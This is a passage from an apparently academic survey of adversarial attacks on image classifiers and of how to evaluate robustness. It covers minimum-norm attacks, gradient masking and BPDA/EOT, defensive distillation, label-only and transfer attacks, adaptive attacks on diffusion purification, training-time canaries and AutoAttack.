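Croce and Hein tested six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five L2 radii each. Averaged over all 30 cases, robust accuracy was 35.6% under FAB with 100 restarts, 44.9% under PGD with 100 restarts, 45.1% under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 56.1% under DeepFool. PGD is known to fail on one of the networks, an MNIST model trained against L∞ changes, but FAB still did best on most measures when Croce and Hein left that network out.

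FAB did less well elsewhere. On a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, it left 33.2% robust accuracy on average, compared with 31.8% for PGD. On the robust MNIST network where the Carlini–Wagner attack failed, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured a median perturbation length of 3.34 for FAB after 10,000 gradient computations, more than twice the length found by several attacks that used fewer computations.

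Brendel and colleagues took the idea of staying at the boundary further in 2019. Their attack starts from an image that already has a wrong label, such as a photograph of something else. A binary search between it and the original finds a first point on the boundary, usually far from the original. From the current point $\tilde{x}$, each step $v$ then solves a small problem:

$$\min_v \|x - (\tilde{x}+v)\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad b^\top v = q, \quad \|v\|_2 \le r,$$

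along with the pixel limits. The vector $b$ is the gradient of the margin at the current point. The first constraint keeps the image on the estimated boundary, with $q$ correcting any drift off it, and the second limits the step to a region where the estimate is reliable. The attack walks along the boundary towards the original image and needs one new gradient per step.

The attack measures gradients only at the boundary between two classes, which helps when the gradient near the original image is useless. Brendel and colleagues tested it on six models and reported that it found smaller perturbations than earlier gradient attacks with the same number of queries. However, it needs a misclassified starting image, and its walk along the boundary can end at a point that is closest to the original only among nearby boundary points. A different starting image may lead to a smaller perturbation.

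### Adjusting the radius during the run

Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), which Rony, Hafemann and colleagues published in 2019, keeps PGD's gradient step but changes the radius after every step. The gradient determines only the direction of the change. The attack then rescales the change to the current radius, and the label determines the next radius:

$$\varepsilon_{k+1} = \begin{cases} 0.95\,\varepsilon_k & \text{if the label is wrong,} \\ 1.05\,\varepsilon_k & \text{if it is still right.} \end{cases}$$

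Suppose the nearest error in the current direction is at a distance of 0.97:

| Radius | Label | Next radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | wrong | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | right | 0.9975 |
| 0.9975 | wrong | 0.9476 |
| 0.9476 | right | 0.9950 |

A success followed by a failure multiplies the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975. The radii therefore decrease slowly, and the attack tests lengths much less than 5% apart even though each step changes the radius by 5%. If the direction stayed fixed, the attack would succeed at a radius of 0.9704 after 24 steps, almost exactly the true distance.

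Each step needs one gradient, so 100 steps take 200 queries. Rony and colleagues reported that as few as 100 steps gave perturbations comparable in length to the Carlini–Wagner attack's on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

DDN uses some of those steps to find the right scale. Its radius starts at 1.0, and shrinking it by 5% at a time to 0.13, a typical distance for an undefended CIFAR-10 network, takes 40 steps. Even with many more steps, DDN can still return perturbations that are longer than necessary. On a normally trained ImageNet network, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured a median length of 0.17 for DDN after 1,000 steps, nearly twice SuperDeepFool's 0.09.

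The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), from Pintor and colleagues, starts with a better guess of the radius. Until its first success, it sets the radius to the length of the current change plus a linear estimate of the remaining distance, which is the margin divided by the length of the margin's gradient. After that, it shrinks or grows the radius by a percentage, as DDN does, but the radius after a success never exceeds the length of the smallest successful change so far. That percentage also falls gradually from 5% to zero, so the last steps make only fine adjustments.

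FMN also works for the L0, L1 and L∞ norms. Pintor and colleagues reported clear gains over earlier attacks for those norms, but only comparable results for L2. Each step takes as much computation as a DDN step. Because its adjustments shrink as it runs, FMN can get stuck before it reaches the boundary. On the robust MNIST network, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that FMN succeeded on 89% of images with 1,000 steps but only 68% with 100.

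Scionis and colleagues combined FMN's radius rule with Auto-PGD to make APGD_min. APGD_min estimates the first radius from the gradient, shrinks the radius towards the length of the best change after a success, and expands it after a failure. The step size changes in proportion to the radius. At Auto-PGD's checkpoints, the attack can also halve the step size and resume from the closest adversarial example so far. Ordinary Auto-PGD resumes from the image with the highest loss, which may be much further from the original than necessary.

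A 500-step run of APGD_min uses 1,000 queries. The evidence for the L2 version comes from its use alongside other attacks. Scionis and colleagues divided 4,000 queries among several attacks, repeatedly giving more to the attack that most improved the combined result per query. On 17 training networks, they gave 1,600 queries to APGD_min with two losses, 1,400 to the primal-dual attack PDGD and 1,000 to the augmented Lagrangian attack ALMA. APGD_min therefore found smaller changes than the other two on some images, although this doesn't show how well it would do alone.

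### Learning the constant within one run: ALMA and PDGD

The Carlini–Wagner attack solves its optimisation problem again for each value of $c$. Constrained optimisation can instead adjust the constant during the search. It minimises $\|\delta\|_2^2$ subject to $m(\delta) \le 0$, where $m$ is the margin. A multiplier $\mu$ replaces $c$, rising while the predicted label is correct and falling once it is wrong.

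PDGD, which Matyasko and Chau introduced in 2021, treats this as a game between two players. One lowers $\|\delta\|_2^2 + \mu\, m(\delta)$ by changing the image. The other raises the same quantity by changing $\mu$. In its basic form, with a step size $\eta$, the second player's move is

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \mu + \eta\, m(\delta)\big).$$

Both players update at every step, so the attack needs one gradient per step and no outer search. Matyasko and Chau reported better L2 results than earlier attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. A known weakness of such games is that the players' updates can cycle around the solution instead of converging to it.

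ALMA, which Rony, Granger and colleagues published in 2021, adds a further penalty that steadies the search. The textbook version of this method, the augmented Lagrangian, minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{2\rho}\Big[\max\big(0,\ \mu+\rho\, m(\delta)\big)^2 - \mu^2\Big]$$

and then sets $\mu$ to $\max(0, \mu + \rho\, m(\delta))$. The constant $\rho$ controls how strongly the method punishes a margin that is still positive.

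The linear example from before shows how it works. The margin is $1 - s$ after a change of length $s$, so the true distance is 1. With $\rho = 2$ and $\mu$ starting at zero, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | μ at the start | Length of the change | Margin left | New μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 0.938 | 0.062 | 1.875 |

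The length approaches 1 and $\mu$ approaches 2, which is the threshold $2m/g^2$ that a Carlini–Wagner attack would have to find by binary search. ALMA updates $\mu$ after every gradient step instead of at the end of each round, and it smooths the updates because the margin of a real network can jump from one step to the next.

ALMA is very accurate when given enough steps. On the robust MNIST network it succeeded on every image, and its median perturbation length of 1.26 after 1,000 steps was the shortest that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found with any attack. SuperDeepFool's median was 1.37, but it used only 52 gradient computations. With 100 steps instead of 1,000, ALMA's median on this network was four times as long. The multiplier needs time to reach the right size, and until then the attack does little to keep the perturbation short.

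### A distance for every image

A fixed-radius attack shows whether each image has an adversarial example that the attack can find within that radius, while a minimum-norm attack gives the size of the smallest perturbation it finds. Suppose a minimum-norm run on five images finds distances of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for four of them and no adversarial example for the fifth. That run gives an estimated robust accuracy of 80% at a radius of 0.25, 60% at 0.5 and 20% at 1.0, whereas a fixed-radius attack at 0.5 would give only the 60% figure.

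Whether this saves time depends on how many radii the evaluator needs. Croce and Hein timed PGD and FAB on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 100 restarts. PGD took 31,900 seconds for five radii, or about 6,400 each, and FAB took 12,093 seconds for all five. PGD would have been quicker for a single radius, and the two would have taken about the same time for two. An evaluator can also speed up PGD by starting with the smallest radius and skipping the images it has already broken.

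A minimum-norm attack can be slightly weaker than a fixed-radius attack at any particular radius. If the closest adversarial example is at distance 0.49 but the attack only finds one at 0.51, the image wrongly counts as robust at radius 0.5. A fixed-radius attack can search the whole ball and may find an adversarial example well away from the closest one.

An image on which the attack found no adversarial example should count as having an infinite distance, because leaving it out makes the classifier look less robust than the attack's results imply. For example, when FMN succeeded on 89% of images, the median distance over its successes would have been only about the 45th percentile over all images.

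Measuring distance can show differences between classifiers that success rates miss. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image for both the ordinary and the distilled CIFAR-10 network, but the mean perturbation length for the closest target class was 0.17 on the ordinary network and 0.36 on the distilled one. They concluded that distillation added almost no value, though it may have roughly doubled the distance to an error, from a very low starting point.

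A poor attack can exaggerate such differences. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Pooling raised the median distance from 0.40 to 0.90 when measured with DeepFool, but only from 0.18 to 0.25 with the Carlini–Wagner attack and from 0.16 to 0.21 with SuperDeepFool. Pooling does seem to have helped, but most of the improvement measured with DeepFool came from DeepFool's errors.

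## Misleading gradients, and attacks that do without them

PGD, DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack and similar attacks all follow gradients. If a model's gradients are useless, these attacks fail whether or not adversarial examples exist, and the model looks robust. This property is called gradient masking. It can arise by accident, or because a defence contains a component that gradients can't pass through. An evaluator who suspects gradient masking can try to repair the gradient or run an attack that doesn't need one.

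### Four ways to lose the gradient

Saturated outputs are the simplest case. Once the probability of the correct class rounds to 1, the cross-entropy gradient vanishes.

A non-differentiable step can have the same effect inside the model. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest eighth before it classifies the image. Raising a pixel from 0.43 to 0.44 changes the rounded value from 0.375 to 0.5, which may help an attacker a lot. But the rounding function is flat on both sides of that jump, so its derivative and the input gradient are both zero.

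A defence that uses randomness, such as resizing the image by a random amount or switching off random neurons, makes the gradient different on every run. A step that helps the attack under one random draw may do nothing under the next.

The gradient of a very deep computation is a product of many derivatives. If a defence runs a network 100 times in a row and each pass shrinks the gradient by a fifth, the gradient ends up at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its original size. If each pass enlarges it by a quarter, it ends up about five billion times larger.

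*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* offers a repair for each of the last three. For non-differentiable steps it introduces the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence on the forward pass but substitutes the derivative of a similar, smooth function on the backward pass. Many defences clean up an image with some function $g$ whose output is close to its input, so the attack can treat $g$ as if it changed nothing:

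$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla f \text{ evaluated at } g(x).$$

In the rounding example, the attack classifies the rounded image, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the unrounded pixels. Each step is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. The attack works far worse, or not at all, if it also uses the smooth substitute on the forward pass.

For randomness, the attack averages gradients over several random draws, a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT):

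$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r[L_r(x)] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L_{r_i}(x),$$

where $L_r$ is the loss under the random draw $r$. Suppose each gradient is a useful part of length 1 plus random noise of length 5. One gradient then has a cosine of about 0.20 with the useful direction. Averaging 20 of them shrinks the noise to about 1.1 and raises the cosine to 0.67.

Attackers can get around deep computation in a defence with a change of variables. Some defences run a long optimisation loop that moves the input to a nearby image of a particular kind, such as one that a generative model can produce. The attacker searches directly among images that the loop does not change, and so does not have to differentiate through it.

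### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues' defensive distillation was the first clear case of a defence that owed its success to masked gradients. It uses a softmax with a temperature $T$:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}.$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. Carlini and Wagner set out the defence in four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, with the softmax at a high temperature, such as 100.
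2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. A handwritten 7 might get 80% for "seven" and 20% for "one".
3. Train a second network of the same shape to reproduce those probabilities, again at the high temperature.
4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

These softer labels were meant to stop the network from overfitting and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples were thought to lie. In early tests, the success rate of existing attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%.

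The final change of temperature explains most of this. During training, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger to compensate. For example, it learns logits of 200, 100 and −100 where an ordinary network would have 2, 1 and −1. At temperature 1, logits this large saturate the softmax, and in most cases the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. Changing the temperature does not change the predicted label of any image, so an image misclassified before the change is still misclassified after it.

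Other attacks failed for other reasons. The original evaluation relied on an attack that changes a few pixels at a time, choosing them from the gradients of the probabilities. A version that used logits avoided the vanishing gradients but still failed, because it gave equal weight to changes in every wrong class's logit, even for classes too unlikely to matter, and larger logits made this flaw worse. The fast gradient sign method failed even after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the temperature, and they couldn't explain why.

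Carlini and Wagner's own attacks, which use the logit margin, succeeded on every image in the L0, L2 and L∞ norms. They then varied the distillation temperature on MNIST. In the original work on distillation, the success rate of the few-pixel attack had fallen from 91% at temperature 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. The mean L2 distance found by their attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). Distillation lengthened the perturbations somewhat compared with an ordinary network, from 1.36 to 1.7 for the easiest target class on MNIST, but the temperature evidently wasn't responsible.

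They also broke the defence without using its gradients. They ran their L2 attack on an ordinary MNIST network, raising the confidence setting $\kappa$ so that this network misclassified the resulting images by a wide margin. When they gave those images to the distilled network, all of them fooled it at $\kappa = 40$. For another ordinary network, $\kappa = 20$ was enough.

### Defences that fell in 2018 and 2020

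Distillation was not an isolated mistake. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences that the ICLR 2018 conference had accepted, all of which claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of them completely and one partly. Four of the cases show the range of causes:

| Defence | What blocked the attack | Limit | Accuracy under the developers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
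|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Non-differentiable encoding of pixels | L∞, 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations | Non-differentiable and random steps | L2, about 1% of the image's own length | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | L∞, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Deep computation | L∞, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |

The image transformations are the clearest L2 case. Guo and colleagues proposed five for ImageNet: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of grey levels, JPEG compression, deleting random pixels and filling them in smoothly, and rebuilding the image from patches of clean ones. The new attack used EOT on the random crops, and BPDA on the grey-level reduction and the compression, with the identity function as the smooth substitute. The last two transformations are both random and non-differentiable, so the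 attack combined EOT and BPDA. It made the network give a randomly chosen wrong label every time, which is harder than causing any wrong label, as an untargeted attack does.

Defense-GAN, the other L2 defence, is designed to replace an MNIST digit with the nearest one that a generative network can produce. Some of the digits the network can produce are themselves adversarial examples, so a perfect version of the defence would leave them unchanged and fail. The real version does not always find the nearest digit, and its errors spoil those adversarial examples. A BPDA attack only partly broke the defence, succeeding 45% of the time.

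A further problem with random defences is that the same image can get a different label on each run. For a defence that switches off random neurons, the paper also reports accuracy under a stricter count, in which an attack succeeds only if the network mislabels the image on all ten runs. Accuracy by this count was still below 10%.

The two defences without masked gradients both used adversarial training, and the new attacks couldn't lower their robust accuracy below what their developers had reported. Adding a gradient-masking component to adversarial training can make a network less robust. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 30% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training alone had about 47% at the same radius. The encoded network had trained against a weak attack, so it hadn't learned to resist a stronger one.

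Evaluations improved after 2018, but many still overstated robustness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defence paper in 2017 tested an attack designed for its own defence, while nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences from leading conferences to cover different ideas. Without any new technique, they substantially lowered the reported accuracy of every one, in most cases to that of a baseline model.

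Tramèr and colleagues found that developers often tested a new defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting the attack. Developers also tended to build attacks as complicated as their defences, with many terms in the loss, but the successful attacks were consistently simpler. Often only one or two components of a defence provided any protection, and attacking those was enough to break it.

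Some losses had a worse problem than bad gradients. Even finding the highest possible loss might not have changed the label, so more steps and restarts can't fix the problem.

One of the 13, k-winners-take-all, is designed to mask gradients. In each layer it keeps the $k$ largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive, so the loss changes abruptly and its local slope poorly predicts its value a short distance away. For loss functions of this kind, Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacks that use only the model's outputs.

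### Searching with scores or labels alone

Square Attack (Andriushchenko et al., 2020) is a random search that needs only the class scores. The L2 version begins with a perturbation of full length ε, made of tiles with random signs. At each step it picks two square windows of the image at random, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the freed length for a new pattern in the other. It keeps the new image only if the margin falls. The windows shrink as the search goes on.

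The squares of L2 lengths add, so if the perturbation has length 0.3 in one window and 0.4 in the other, the new pattern can have length $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$ without changing the total. The attack therefore uses the whole radius at every step and uses its queries to search for where to place the perturbation. Each trial takes one forward pass. A common limit is 5,000 queries per image, compared with a total of 200 forward and backward passes for a 100-step run of PGD.

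The Boundary Attack needs less information still. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced it in 2018 for models that reveal only a label. It starts from an image that already has a wrong label and takes random steps:

1. Move sideways in a random direction, staying at the same L2 distance from the original image.
2. Move slightly towards the original.
3. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong. Otherwise go back.

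The attack adjusts its step sizes so that a reasonable share of its trials succeed. It suits L2 because its sideways moves follow a sphere around the original image and every inward move shortens the perturbation. It uses no loss function, so a flat loss cannot stall it. But each query returns only a yes or no, so the attack typically needs many thousands of queries.

HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2020), makes better use of each label. Each round starts with a binary search along the line between the current image and the original, which finds a point on the decision boundary. The attack then tries small random changes to that point and records which ones give a wrong label. It flips the sign of the changes that don't, then averages them all to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. A step in that direction gives the image for the next round.

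How good is the estimate? For a flat boundary in $n$ dimensions, the cosine between the estimate from $B$ random trials and the true perpendicular is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2B}{2B + \pi n}}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, the cosine between the estimated and true perpendiculars to the decision boundary is 0.14 with 100 queries and 0.41 with 1,000. For a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, it is only 0.06 with 1,000 queries. A white-box attack computes the exact perpendicular with one forward and one backward pass. HopSkipJump by default uses $100\sqrt{t}$ random trials in round $t$, so a budget of 20,000 queries covers a little over 40 rounds.

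Brunner (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the number of queries a label-only attack needs by biasing the random directions it tries. The attack favours smooth, low-frequency patterns, concentrates on selected regions of the image, and uses gradients from another model. Many published defences gave no real protection against it, although a few did. It also worked on commercial image services.

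The gradient-based boundary attack described earlier avoids the poor gradients near the original image. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, compared it with two other L2 attacks after tuning all three. The figures are median untargeted L2 distances on 1,000 images:

| Network | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | Boundary with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
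| MNIST, trained against L∞ attacks | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, trained with a provable L∞ bound | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The first network appears to be the one that kept fairly good accuracy against L2 PGD at a radius of 4.5, yet half of its images have an adversarial example within 1.15. On the distilled network, all three attacks give almost the same results, because they all use logits or log-probabilities that do not saturate in the same way. A wide spread between good attacks, as in the first row, suggests that the gradients are hindering at least one of them. Close agreement is more reassuring, but the attacks could all be missing the same examples.

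### Attacks made on another model

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a white-box attack on another model, the surrogate, and then runs the target on the finished images. The search makes no queries to the target, so masked gradients in the target can't interfere with it.

The choice of surrogate matters a great deal. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained 36 ImageNet architectures and compared a selection of them with ordinary versions as surrogates. They used 2,000 images and a large L∞ radius of 16/255. The table gives the target's average accuracy, so lower means a stronger attack:

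| Surrogate | Adversarially trained target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

An evaluator who tested a robust network with images from an ordinary surrogate would have measured 48%, whereas a better surrogate gave 13%. Awad and colleagues present this as a security risk, since publishing robust models gives attackers better surrogates, but the result is also useful for checking a defence. The experiment used only L∞ attacks, so the size of the effect under L2 is uncertain.

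### Warning signs

Certain results are impossible if an attack is working properly, and most of them are cheap to look for. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five, each with a reason:

- An attack with no limit on its radius should succeed on every image, because it could swap in an image from another class.
- A larger radius should not lower the success rate, because the larger ball contains the smaller one.
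- An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step. If it doesn't, the longer search is probably stuck at a local maximum of the loss.
- A white-box attack should beat a black-box one. The white-box attacker has all the same information and more, and could run the black-box attack if nothing else worked.
- If 100,000 random points in the ball include an adversarial example, a gradient attack should find one too.

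The same reasoning applies to adding steps to an attack that already has many, because extra steps can't weaken an attack that keeps its best image. The developers' own results for thermometer encoding included a warning sign, since images transferred from another model cut accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack left it at 80%.

A recent defence shows how to read these signs in an L2 test. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, built a CIFAR-10 classifier from coupled oscillators, simulated units that pull one another into step. The oscillators start in random states. It labels 86.8% of images correctly without an attack. At an L2 radius of 0.5, its robust accuracy was:

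| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| White-box PGD, 10 steps | 82.32% |
| White-box PGD, 20 steps | 82.28% |
| White-box PGD, 50 steps | 82.26% |
| White-box PGD, 100 steps | 82.11% |
| Transfer from a ResNet-50 | 78.52% |

Habibi and colleagues take the steady fall in accuracy with more attack steps as a sign of informative gradients. But the whole fall is 0.2 points, which the classifier's randomness might produce. The transfer attack also beat the white-box attack by 3.6 points without using the target's gradients, which is a clear warning sign that those gradients are misleading. They acknowledge the same reversal in their L∞ tests (70.6% with transfer against 76.6% with the main white-box attack) and say that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figure further, but they don't comment on the L2 case. The L2 robust accuracy is at most about 78.5%, and probably lower, since some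 images may survive the transfer attack but not the white-box one. An adversarially trained surrogate might also lower it.

They also cite Square Attack as evidence against gradient masking. It left 81.8% accuracy in the L∞ test, so it was weaker than the white-box attack, as expected if gradients aren't masked. The transfer result shows that one such check isn't enough, because a black-box attack that fails to beat the white-box attack may just be weak.

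Black-box attacks are especially likely to overestimate the robustness of randomised defences. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran Square Attack for 5,000 steps on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, at an L∞ radius of 8/255. The attack cut an undefended network's accuracy from 98.1% to 9.1%, but with a randomised defence called DiffPure, accuracy fell only from 93.9% to 92.2%. Two other query attacks and a transfer attack did little better against DiffPure. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 show that DiffPure is less robust than these results suggest.

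### An adaptive attack on diffusion purification

An evaluator designs an adaptive attack for a particular defence, with full knowledge of how that defence works. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a good test of such attacks because it combines randomness with very deep computation.

DiffPure puts a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images step by step. The defence first adds Gaussian noise:

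$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the amount of noise grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and the classifier labels the result. The noise should drown out the adversarial change, so that the cleaned image no longer contains it. Too little noise leaves the change in place, and too much destroys the picture.

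A direct gradient attack has to backpropagate through every denoising step, and the original version has dozens. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of each step, which takes too much memory, so early evaluations used shortcuts. Nie and colleagues, for example, used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. *NADD* (2026) points out that the approximations in this method make the gradient inexact.

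Li and colleagues computed the full gradient with checkpointing, which stores only a few intermediate results and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. Their attack is otherwise standard PGD with EOT:

1. Pass the current image through the defence and the classifier 20 times, with new random noise each time.
2. Backpropagate through the whole computation for each run, and average the 20 gradients.
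3. Take a PGD step and project the image back into the ball.
4. Repeat for 200 steps.

For one CIFAR-10 image, this takes 4,000 runs of the complete defence, forwards and backwards. Li and colleagues compared it with earlier evaluations of DiffPure at an L∞ radius of 8/255:

| Evaluation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.4% |
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | 71.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2023 | 53.5% |
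| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 51.1% |
| Full gradient, 200 steps, 20 noise samples | 45.8% |
| Full gradient, 200 steps, 40 noise samples | 45.6% |
| Full gradient, 400 steps, 20 noise samples | 46.2% |

BPDA, which had defeated several defences in 2018, was the weakest attack here. This illustrates Tramèr and colleagues' warning that an attack that is adaptive for one defence need not be adaptive for another. The last two rows are a convergence check. Doubling the noise samples or the steps changed the result by less than the variation between repeated runs, which was a little over one point. Increasing either further would therefore probably not help, though a different loss or kind of search might.

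Li and colleagues then used the same attack at an L2 radius of 1, with a larger classifier and a faster version of DiffPure that needs only five denoising steps. DiffPure had 92.5% accuracy before the attack and 60.8% ± 2.3 points under it. Four networks adversarially trained only against L∞ attacks had between 27.6% and 32.3% robust accuracy at the same radius. DiffPure does seem to have real L2 robustness, and the comparison shows that it is more robust than these networks to an attack that none of them was trained to resist. It doesn't show that DiffPure would beat a network trained for L2.

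The number of denoising steps had little effect on robustness. With one step instead of five, L2 robust accuracy was 59.6%, within the margin of error of the five-step result. The four extra steps therefore made the defence harder to evaluate without making it more robust. An evaluator can test the one-step version first, which needs a fifth of the denoising.

Li and colleagues' own defence, ADBM, retrains the diffusion model on images that contain adversarial changes. It reached 63.3% in the L2 test, 2.5 points above DiffPure. Each figure has an uncertainty of about two points, so the L2 result alone is weak evidence of an improvement.

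*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that PGD with EOT succeeds more often against purification defences than AutoAttack does. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) therefore uses both attacks, including at an L2 radius of 0.5. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds a loss on the partly denoised images, so the attack gets a signal from the middle of the computation as well as the end. It reports much better results than earlier adaptive attacks.

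In 2026, *TARO* tested a variant of DiffPure against DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes, and measured 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This result is compatible with the 60.8% because the two attacks search different sets of images. DiffBreak limits how different the image looks by a perceptual measure, and sets no L2 limit.

Corrected figures can take a long time to replace the old ones. In 2026, Habibi and colleagues still compared their oscillator network with DiffPure's original 71.3%, two years after Li and colleagues measured 45.8%.

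### Planting a weakness for the attack to find

The warning signs compare attacks with one another, so they can miss a failure that all the attacks share. An alternative is to plant a weakness in the classifier and check whether the attack finds it. In 2022, Zimmermann and colleagues proposed a strict version of this test, which modifies the last part of the network so that every test image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example inside the ball. An attack that fails to find one is too weak. They applied the test to 13 published defences, and the attacks originally used to evaluate those defences failed it in 11 cases.

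Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, plant the weakness during training. They borrow the idea from privacy research, where a canary is a marked training example that shows whether a model has memorised its data. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a reference model and use it to choose about 1% of the training images (500 for CIFAR-10) that appear to lie close to a decision boundary.
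2. Replace each chosen image's label with the most likely wrong class.
3. Train the defended model on the altered data.
4. Keep the canaries for which the model has learned the false label, and attack each one to bring back the true label.

To rank the images, they estimate how low an attack could push the margin $m$ between the true and false labels. For an L∞ radius ε the estimate is

$$m(x) - \varepsilon\,\|\nabla m(x)\|_1.$$

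The L2 version of the formula uses the gradient's L2 norm, and the formula gives a negative value exactly when the linear distance from the earlier section is less than ε.

On three CIFAR-10 defences based on adversarial training, the attack changed canaries far more often than ordinary images. The radius is 8/255 in L∞:

| Defence | Successful attacks on ordinary images | Canaries returned to their true label |
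|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 36.8% | 91.1% |
| MART | 35.5% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 38.7% | 64.3% |

Jung and Szyller conclude that standard evaluations miss the weakest behaviour of these defences. Their results are less alarming than that suggests, because much of the gap between canaries and ordinary images probably comes from the mislabelling. A canary is a mislabelled image surrounded by correctly labelled images of its true class, so it should be easy to push back to its true label. When they picked canaries and false labels at random for TRADES, the attack still restored the true labels of 52% of the learned canaries, compared with 39% success on ordinary images. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how robust the model is on correctly labelled images.

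The canaries may be more useful as a check on the attack. If the attack restores the true labels of 91% of them, the gradients must give it useful directions. A low rate would be harder to interpret, because the classifier may not assign a canary's true label to any point within the radius.

The L2 experiment used randomised smoothing, a defence that adds Gaussian noise to the input and can provide a proven radius within which the label is stable. The average proven radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. The attack restored 27% of the learned canaries, but never within the proven radius. A success within that radius would have meant that the proof or the code behind it was wrong.

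## AutoAttack and RobustBench, the standard test

Every attack described so far fails badly on some classifier, and an evaluator who chooses and tunes the attacks may choose ones that fail on the classifier being tested. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, removes most of that choice by running four attacks with fixed settings. The evaluator supplies only the classifier, the images, the norm and the radius. RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank published classifiers.

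### Four attacks in a row

The attacks run in this order:

| Attack | Runs per image | Length of each run | Maximum passes through the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD (APGD) with cross-entropy | 1, untargeted | 100 steps | 200 |
| APGD with the targeted DLR loss | 9, one per target class | 100 steps | 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB | 9, one per target class | 100 steps | 2,700 |
| Square Attack | 1, untargeted | 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

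Both versions of APGD try to maximize a loss inside the ball, FAB searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack is a random search that uses only class scores. The nine targets are the highest-ranked wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes.

Croce and Hein chose the targeted versions of APGD-DLR and FAB because they were usually stronger. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet, targeting lowered robust accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons for APGD-DLR and 29 of 32 for FAB. On MNIST the untargeted versions mostly did better, but Square Attack beat both. Croce and Hein left the cross-entropy attack untargeted because that form is widely used and did best against randomised defences.

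Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image that survives all four takes about 9,700 passes, while one that the first attack breaks takes at most 200, so robust classifiers are slow to test. Croce and colleagues took 15.1 hours on one graphics processor to test a CIFAR-10 network with 78.8% robust accuracy in L2.

The software documentation by Croce and colleagues includes an example with 50 images, two of the attacks and an L∞ radius of 8/255. The network classified 46 of the images correctly. APGD with cross-entropy made the network misclassify 19 of those, and APGD with DLR did the same for one of the remaining 27. That left 26 correct, so robust accuracy was 26/50, or 52%.

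### Counting an image as broken

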